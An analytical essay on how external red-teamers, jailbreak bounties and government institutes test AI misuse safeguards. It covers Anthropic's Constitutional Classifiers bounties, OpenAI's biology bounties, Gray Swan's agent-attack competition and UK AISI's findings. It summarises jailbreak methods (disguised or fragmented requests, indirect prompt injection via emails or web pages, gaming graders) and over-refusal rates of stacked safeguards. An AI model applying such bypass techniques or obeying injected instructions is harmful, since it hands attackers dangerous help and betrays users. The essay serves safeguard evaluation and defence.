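# External red-teaming and bug bounties as evidence that AI misuse safeguards work

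## Misuse safeguards and the outsiders who test them

Companies that build large AI models fit them with misuse safeguards, which are technical measures to stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions from the system, such as instructions for a biological weapon or help breaking into a computer network. To show that these safeguards work, the companies often point to attacks by outsiders. Some of these outsiders do red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Others take part in a bounty programme, a standing or time-limited offer of money to anyone outside the company who finds and reports a defined kind of failure. Both groups are usually looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting or operating a model that gets past its safeguards. If good attackers fail to find one, the developer has some evidence that its safeguards hold. The strength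 of that evidence depends on who looked, what they were given to attack, and what happened to their findings.

### How the layers fit together

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with roughly the safeguards they expect large AI companies to use. These safeguards are easiest to understand by following one request through them.

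A user has to pass an identity check to get an account. Their conversations are then monitored by classifiers, which are separate automated systems that block content they classify as harmful. An input classifier checks each request before it reaches the model. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous questions, but if it answers one anyway, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can still block the answer. Both classifiers log what they block, so the developer can monitor a user across many conversations. Someone who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities. The identity check also makes it hard for a banned user to return under a new name.

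The same developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it updates the model and the classifiers using the jailbreaks it has learned of. So a bounty is both a safeguard and a source of evidence about the other safeguards.

Developers layer safeguards because each one misses some attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates this "defence-in-depth" with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in the next. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But a disguise that fools the input classifier may well fool the output classifier too, and then the true figure is much closer to one in ten. The layers' separate miss rates don't show whether their misses are independent, so someone has to attack all the layers together to find out.

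Stacking safeguards can also block more harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with no added defences refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. With a guard model (a kind of classifier), 26 went unanswered, and with a prompt that primed the model to refuse, 39 did. A developer could make its product very hard to misuse by making it nearly useless, so the safeguards that outsiders test are always a compromise between preventing misuse and keeping the product useful.

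### Testing safeguards and testing capabilities

People often confuse capability tests with safeguard tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a capability test that the company ran before releasing GPT-5. It gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, harmful or not. The experts tried out their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice. A capability test like this measures uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. The experts didn't have to get past any safeguards. They would have been testing safeguards if they had tried to extract the same guidance from the finished product. A worrying score on the capability test is a reason to have safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the ones in place work.

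### Five steps, and two jobs for outsiders

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, and in 2025 it proposed a procedure for evaluating misuse safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it is making.
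2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous people from having access at all, and some keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft of the model itself falls outside the procedure.
3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red-teaming (of the whole set or of single parts), from existing collections of test prompts, or from automated attacks by other AI systems.
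4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly, since new jailbreaks keep appearing.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements. UK AISI sees value in showing this justification to outsiders for criticism and in posting a version, redacted if need be, for the public.

Third parties, meaning people or organizations outside the developer, enter at step three, where UK AISI gives them two possible roles. They can gather the evidence, as a bounty platform or a red-teaming firm does, or assess evidence that the developer gathered itself. A company can truthfully say "external experts were involved" in either case, but the two roles catch quite different mistakes.

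The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes what attackers and reviewers each need. An attacker needs a system with representative safeguards switched on, a list of known weaknesses to avoid rediscovering them, and a clear statement of which content is off limits. A reviewer mostly needs documents: test designs, scoring rules, results, and the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision to release. A good reviewer can use these to notice that a test of "bioweapons capability" really measures textbook microbiology, or that the developer has treated a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that the risk is absent. But documents describe the safeguards as designed, and a reviewer who never uses the system can't tell whether it runs as described or discover new ways to bypass the safeguards. An attacker might do both, though even expert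 teams miss problems.

The Forum also describes using outsiders to supply expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal tests. It says this is less about checking the developer's claims, so it seems fair to count it as the developer's own testing.

For its release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious actor could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the rest. This review concerned the model's capabilities, but a review of safeguard tests could follow the same pattern.

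Not every developer has committed to outside checks of either kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety policies, partly on whether a third party verifies that the safeguards are good enough. At least one policy scored zero on that criterion because it did not mention third-party verification.

Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, developed the five steps into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Experts first write a set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer plots each red-teamer's hours spent against requests fulfilled. Real bans would keep interrupting this work, so instead of banning red-teamers, the developer tells them when they would have lost their accounts and adds time to their recorded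 hours. A second team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity check. The developer feeds the curves into a model of how long a novice attacker would be willing to keep trying, and compares the resulting risk with the risk if the AI had never been released.

I'll-or-nothing verdicts have no place in this scheme.

 What comes out is an amount of effort, which the developer can compare with the effort a real attacker would make.

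### Where the practice came from

Outside testing of AI borrows from software security. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), software vendors and the independent researchers who found flaws in their products were antagonists at first. They settled on bug bounties, which paid the researchers, and agreed disclosure periods, which gave vendors time to fix a flaw before it became public. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed that AI developers try the same for bias and safety problems, since people unconnected to a developer had little incentive and no formal route to report them. They warned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance, and that a flaw in an AI system, unlike many software bugs, may have no ready fix. In 2021, Twitter ran a bounty for bias in its image-cropping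 algorithm. OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Those early testers found a type of wording that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

### Who the outsiders are

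Participants in an open bounty programme select themselves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that, unlike red-teamers, they are not vetted beforehand. The developer pays only for findings that meet its terms. Participants generally have the same access to the system as a customer, and it is unclear how much this limits them.

Developers choose the firms and individual experts they contract with, and usually pay them. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors money or credits for using its models, regardless of the result, though some decline. Assessors' access varies widely. Ahmad and colleagues describe a range from early snapshots without any safeguards to the released product. Only the released product fully matches what users get, and by then users already have it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external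 testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often worked on the final version shortly before release. Some contractors are now starting to work inside the developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that staff from the consulting firm Accenture will test safeguards, among other things, with access comparable to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

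Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are publicly funded and choose their own testers, but they need a developer's cooperation to access a model before release. AISI has examined safeguards before and after release, including those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The UK government says AISI's findings inform dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, so the public is one of several audiences.

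Other researchers test models without an invitation from the developer. They choose their own targets, find their own funding and work with whatever access the public has. They can also set their own standards, as the research group FAR.AI did with its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard covers weapons and cyberattacks and tests models against jailbreaks that are already widely accessible. Its standard requires only reasonable defences against a designated set of these jailbreaks, and several frontier models did not meet it.

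Outside reviewers of a developer's reports do not attack its systems. The developer chooses them and decides what to show them, which can be much more than the public sees. The nonprofit evaluator METR, for example, wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned automated research rather than misuse, using a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Payment varies from case to case, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company among the conditions of independence. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access, so those reviewers may come to rely less on what the company writes down.

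### From a failed attack to a working safeguard

A developer may report a null result, meaning that the attackers in a test did not find what they were looking for. To conclude from this that the safeguards work, a reader has to accept four premises.

1. Able people tried hard enough. Red-teaming is only as good as the red-teamers, and Clymer and colleagues make it an explicit claim in their safety case that these are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with adequate resources and a real incentive to succeed.
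2. They attacked the system that is in use. Companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access for a fresh assessment, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of outside assessment.
3. Someone graded their findings correctly. A grader must judge whether an answer is dangerous or merely sounds it, and whether the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, or a narrow one that unlocks a single behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues expect the knowledge this takes to rise as models improve.
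4. The results reached the people who rely on them undistorted. Most readers learn of outside tests from a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* found that these often lack details of method. Testers' own publications can pass through the developer's hands too. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it opened with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

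## How a bounty programme for jailbreaks works

Almost any AI model will produce something harmful if enough people try for long enough. A developer that pays outsiders for jailbreaks therefore has to decide how serious a failure must be to qualify for payment, and most of the programme's other rules follow from that decision. The rules also matter to readers, because how much they can learn from a result in which nobody won depends on what winning required.

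Anthropic has been fairly open about the rules of its bounty programmes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test the company ran in 2024 through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes. Later programmes changed the numbers but kept most of the design.

### One programme from start to finish

The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the architecture to the participants.

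All participants got the same ten forbidden questions, which Anthropic chose because the answers wouldn't be dangerous in themselves. More than 30 reports contained a good enough answer to the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest. The same people might well have beaten the same system if all ten questions had been easy, so Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a malicious actor would need answered.

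For the full reward, a participant had to get answers to all ten questions with one technique. The reasoning is that making a weapon takes many steps, and novices can't tell good instructions from bad ones, so they need detailed and reliable help at nearly every step. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of independent steps. Suppose a jailbreak yields a detailed answer 60% of the time, as their best participant's did, and any step without a detailed answer fails. The chance of getting through ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Their version also allows for partial answers, and they stress that it is only an illustration. Someone who could fill the gaps from a textbook would do better.

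Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, judging them on available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. Those invited included professors, professional red-teamers and keen newcomers. Of these, 183 met the paper's definition of an active participant, which was sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, and less for a technique that got answers to fewer questions.

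A participant who thought they had found a jailbreak sent in the model's answers as a report. Anthropic told them which answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could then try once more. A real weapon-maker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

Anthropic automated the grading of the 113 reports on weapons science. A helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, first answered each of the ten questions. Another model turned those answers into a checklist of key facts, and a grader model counted how many of the facts appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the helpful-only answers.

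The last step is to fix the flaws that participants reported. A developer may keep the system unchanged during a test, so that everyone attacks the same version, and then use the reports to build a better one.

### What the participants found in 2024

No report passed on all ten questions, but nine reports passed on more than six. When the researchers required roughly all the detail an unguarded model would give, instead of half, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, almost all of it for partial successes.

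Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, but contestants had to find one that worked on all ten questions. A technique that worked on nine would have failed the contest, though it would arguably have met the definition.

One report did seem to answer everything. The researchers traced it to a fault in Anthropic's set-up of the system, which sent up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful, so they did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair if the question is whether the classifiers can recognise harmful text, but an attacker would hardly care which component had failed. The researchers also conclude that red-teamers should test the surrounding infrastructure.

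The grader also had weaknesses. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited its checklist more than they got past the safeguards. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write so much that it scored points through length alone. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the results slightly understate how strong the safeguards were.

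Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this test is an estimate. The researchers based it on usage logs, which they calibrated by paying participants $50 to report how long they had worked. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the published figure reflects the low end of the interval. They warn that the whole range may still be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

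The biggest reservation is that the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and the researchers acknowledge that they favoured robustness over usability.

### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic next opened a version of the system to the public for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that launched the demo and later reported its results, describes a game with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Players learned at once from an automated grader whether they had passed. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

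Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The participant count seems to exclude anyone who tried but never passed the first question, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing it. Nobody cleared every level in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh.

Anthropic judged one of the four techniques universal and a second borderline, because the team that found it had to give the model parts of the answer to get past the last question. The other two winners used several jailbreaks to clear the levels, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic added awards for the winners who had missed the advertised prizes, and the four teams shared $55,000.

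Testers found no universal jailbreak in the 2024 test but found one in the demo, after a broadly similar number of hours. The most striking difference between the two systems is how often they refused harmless requests. By February, Anthropic had an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant. The demo apparently used this version, which Anthropic could plausibly ship, so it is a better guide to real products than the 2024 test.

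Refusals may not explain the whole difference, however. The demo covered one kind of weapon instead of four and had eight questions instead of ten. Anyone could enter, and players could consult the grader as often as they liked, whereas participants in 2024 got one retry. Each of these changes probably helped the attackers.

Anthropic points out that the demo was also easier for attackers than a real deployment would be. A real attacker has no grader, and in a real deployment Anthropic could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and patch holes as they appear. It made no changes during the demo. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week.

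The automated grader also made mistakes here. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question, apparently because it was a Claude model and the material was about chemical weapons. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different result if graded again. Most players ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question and failed the eighth.

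### The next generation of classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited experienced red-teamers to attack an updated set of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before deploying them. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. When the programme closed, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of biology jailbreaks circulating on public forums. It reported no results at the time.

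In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared results from four generations of the system. The oldest guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its figures probably come at least partly from the May programme. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in that generation, after an average of 27 hours' work each.

These tests used eight questions and the same half-detail rule as before. Cunningham and colleagues counted a single attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to all eight.

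| System | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single "exchange" classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

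Between the first and second rows of the table, Anthropic responded to two kinds of attack. Some attackers had noticed that the output classifier saw the model's answer without the question, so a disguised answer could look harmless. Others broke a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic responded with the "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. Later versions recovered that cost by screening all traffic with a cheap check and passing only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

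Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, using two such disguises. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. This is a good reason for a bounty to grade the quality of answers instead of just checking whether the model refused. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

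Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems, mostly in the attackers' favour. It replaced four of the eight questions and released the old ones, with their checklists, for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and moved money from partial successes to universal ones. An answer with at least three-quarters of the detail of an unguarded model's answer earned a 5% bonus.

Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, and the final system did best, at 0.005 against 0.019 for the oldest. But these rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. Assuming attempts are independent, if the final system had been exactly as weak as the two-stage cascade, there would still have been about a 50% chance of finding at most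 one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it had been as weak as the oldest system, the chance would have been about 12%. The newer systems are probably better than the oldest, but the bounty results don't really show which of the newer three is the most robust.

The zero in the third row has a more serious problem. None of the bounty's 569,000 attempts at the two-stage cascade produced a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account for general readers, says that no red-teamer has yet found a universal jailbreak in the final system, but omits the experts' success against the previous version.

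Anthropic now runs a standing programme on HackerOne, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic reviews applications as they come in and asks accepted applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. They then get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the live classifiers attached. Another stated aim of the programme is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

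### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series with a narrower definition of success. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that would get answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI vetted the entrants, who needed experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

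OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same prizes and one extra condition, that the winning prompt must not set off OpenAI's moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition and the $25,000 prize, cut the questions to five, and limited testing to one product, Codex Desktop. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the series a private standing programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

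OpenAI's rules, as worded, are in some ways harder on an attacker than Anthropic's. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 test could gradually get past the model's safeguards over many turns, and some did, whereas OpenAI asks for a single prompt. Anthropic also pays for each new jailbreak, but OpenAI's dated contests promise the full prize only to the first finder, so a second participant with an equally good technique could have received only a discretionary award. OpenAI's rules are easier in another respect, because a jailbreak has to work on five questions rather than ten. A null result would therefore mean something rather different at each company.

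OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from its biology bounties. There is no public count of participants, hours or reports, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone won. It doubled the reward, but that doesn't show whether anyone had claimed the old one. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had, or because somebody had and it wanted more jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which came out on the same day as the new reward, describes safeguard tests by automated attackers, four private red-teaming organisations and UK AISI, but its account of those tests contains no bounty results. Until OpenAI publishes some, outsiders can learn little from the bounties except that the company asked for jailbreaks.

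### An open competition with a lower bar

At the other extreme, attackers in one competition beat every model they were given. Gray Swan AI, a company that runs a public arena for attacks on AI systems, held the competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and UK AISI, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

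The targets were AI agents, models with access to tools such as a shop's checkout or a clinic's records. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a rule for the agent to follow and a specific way to break it. In one, a shopping assistant had data showing that its user was 14, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and human experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals.

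In Gray Swan's contest, a single violation of a single rule counted as a success, which is the main reason its results look so different from Anthropic's. A technique that works on any given question half the time, independently of the others, would succeed on at least one of eight questions 255 times out of 256, but on all eight only once in 256. Gray Swan's rule measures something like the first number and a universal-jailbreak bounty something like the second, so the same model could do very badly in one contest and almost perfectly in the other.

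Gray Swan's prizes also gave participants good reason to collect as many small successes as possible. The $171,800 pool rewarded the number of successful breaks, their speed, and the first break of each target.

Only about half of the competition's design tested misuse safeguards, with the user as the attacker, as in the gun example. In the rest, the attacker hid instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page or an email, and the user was the victim. These indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and direct ones in 5.7%. The 5.7% figure is more relevant to how well models resist their own users, but it averages results from models that varied widely, of which Anthropic's Claude models did best.

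The findings still matter despite the low bar, because a single successful attack can do serious damage when it causes a forbidden payment or leaks a medical record. The researchers also collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One try broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten tries broke nearly all of them for most models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

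*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) uses data from a later competition that covered 41 harmful behaviours. For some pairs of model and behaviour, the data included no successful attack.

Some programmes set an intermediate standard. OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty, which covers problems such as the hijacking of a user's agent, requires an attack to work at least half the time but doesn't require it to be universal.

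### What the reward buys

The payouts are modest when spread over everyone who took part. Anthropic paid $95,000 in 2024, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and $55,000 in February 2025, or about $15 per estimated hour. For the final system of 2026, even a full $35,000 for the one high-risk vulnerability would have averaged $20 an hour over the 1,736 hours. Gray Swan paid less than $3 per successful attack.

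A winner who found a universal jailbreak in the oldest of the four classifier systems after the average 27 hours, and received $25,000, would have earned more than $900 an hour. A bounty attracts a great deal of effort from people who will mostly earn little or nothing, and it is probably good at finding whatever a clever person can find in a week or two. It gives people little reason to spend six months on the problem, or to build expensive tools, unless they are confident of winning. The experts who broke the two-stage cascade with automated tools were working outside the bounty.

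Sharma and colleagues also worry that participants in their test might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. Participants got paid as soon as they obtained answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to go further. The later bonus for detailed answers partly fixed this.

The best comparison for these rewards would be what a working jailbreak is worth to a criminal, but there seems to be no public figure for that. A universal biology jailbreak may barely have a market price, since the people who would most want one are few and unlikely to advertise. The nearest comparison is with ordinary software flaws, which several kinds of buyers have long competed for. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that OpenAI would pay up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings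 in its conventional security programme. That is more than three times what it offers for a universal jailbreak that gets past its biological safeguards.

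## Attacks by contracted experts and government institutes

Contracted experts and government testers can see much more of a system than bounty hunters, who mostly see what a customer sees. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI let four private red-teaming organisations and UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block. It also showed them immediately how its classifiers had labelled their messages, and it gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies. This is grey-box access, in which the tester sees some of the system's inner workings. A customer learns only that a request failed, but these testers could see which part of the system had blocked their requests and why. OpenAI gave them this access because it should help them find weak points faster than a real attacker would.

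The four private organisations got access on 3 June, a little over a month before the release. When they reported a jailbreak, OpenAI changed the safeguards and the organisations attacked again. In a bounty, the target may stay unchanged throughout.

Most of these testers had worked with OpenAI's systems before. The company prefers organisations that have worked with it over many launches, because they already know how it classifies forbidden content and can build on their earlier attacks. This makes sense for finding flaws, but it makes results harder to compare between models. If the same team breaks this year's model in half the time it needed for last year's, the reason may be weaker safeguards or the team's greater skill.

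Contracted experts are usually paid for their time, whether or not they succeed, because people paid only for success may lose interest when the task is very hard. In 2026, Anthropic held a small private bounty on its model Claude Fable 5, and none of the 2,000 submissions worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company then continued the programme as red-teaming paid by the hour, because the task was so difficult and it wanted to keep participants engaged.

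Repeated rounds can also show whether a repair blocks more than the jailbreak that prompted it, which a single test can't. Suppose a team finds a universal jailbreak in six hours, the developer fixes it, and the team finds another in six hours. The developer has fixed one flaw and learned that others are just as easy to find. If the second jailbreak takes sixty hours, the repair probably made other jailbreaks harder to find too. The time taken to find each new jailbreak after the last repair is therefore the figure to look for, but developers rarely publish it.

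### UK AISI's record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and published its first overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. According to UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. But they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and the level of protection varied from company to company.

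Increasing the time needed to find a jailbreak from minutes to hours deters some attackers but hardly affects others. Seven hours is enough to put off someone who is merely curious, but it is only one working day for a skilled team with a motive. That figure is also for specialists who attack models for a living. A novice might need weeks or never succeed, but could still use a jailbreak that someone else found and shared.

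Some of the institute's work continues independently of any particular release. In May 2025 it began an ongoing collaboration with OpenAI to attack the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Unlike pre-release testers, those who continue after launch can keep looking for weaknesses for as long as a patient attacker would.

Pre-release tests have to fit the developer's schedule, which can leave fixes unverified. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of work. A configuration problem then kept the institute from checking the final version, so it could not say whether the last round of fixes had helped.

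UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its launch and reported universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some of these worked throughout long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, searching for software vulnerabilities and developing exploits (programs that take advantage of them). The testers often needed only hours to find one. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but UK AISI told the company that it expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

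That expectation is the most informative part of the result. OpenAI reports that it had mitigated every finding from the four private organisations before launch, and that it had also worked to mitigate the specific jailbreaks from UK AISI. Both statements can be true even if an expert can still find a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI published no times for the separate rounds, so an outsider can't tell whether the later jailbreaks were harder to find than the first, though "often within hours" suggests that they weren't much harder.

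OpenAI's own automated attacks on GPT-5.6 also show that fixing a jailbreak doesn't necessarily fix the weakness behind it. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips to search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model must reproduce known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after repairs it solved none. That last result covers only this one attack, and UK AISI was finding others.

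The 83.0% shows that this jailbreak barely reduced the quality of the model's answers, unlike the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4. UK AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to leave GPT-5.6 as capable as before on public tests of offensive hacking.

The drop from 83% to 10% before any repairs, however, shows how much the length of a task helps the defender. A CyberGym task can take hundreds of separate actions, and the safeguards can intervene at each one. If a task takes 100 actions and the safeguards have an independent 2.3% chance of blocking each one, they will stop about 90% of tasks, since 0.977^100 is roughly 0.1. Real actions aren't independent, and a disguise that works once may well keep working, which could explain how UK AISI got through long tasks anyway.

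The GPT-5.6 result may make the safeguards look weaker than they are. UK AISI had the grey-box access described above, which no criminal has, and an outsider who needs many failed attempts may get banned before succeeding. All the UK AISI jailbreaks that OpenAI describes were in cybersecurity, where the safeguards may be weaker. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

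### What Anthropic published before releasing Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with an unusually detailed account of who had attacked its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic gave the same model without some of its safeguards, named Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of vetted partners. So the case for letting the public use Fable 5 depended largely on the safeguards.

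When the classifiers detect a request about hacking, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers in place of Fable 5. Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks for the testers, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. It chose tasks that models at the level of the earlier Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. This was a good design choice, because if a tester failed, the likely reason was the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill.

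| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, and roughly five on another technique | A narrow jailbreak that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, others on simpler tasks, no universal one |
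| 10a Labs | The cyber classifiers, on one ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks; hours not given | No harmful answer to any single request |
| UK AISI | Launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable completion |

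The largest number in the table, 100,000 attempts, is one of the harder ones to interpret. Over about 1,000 hours, it averages 36 seconds per attempt. Some of the tasks needed long interactions, so a large share of the attempts presumably ended in an early block or were quick variations on an earlier try. Hours are a better measure of effort, and 1,000 is well below the 1,736 hours that participants spent on the final system in Anthropic's earlier biology bounty.

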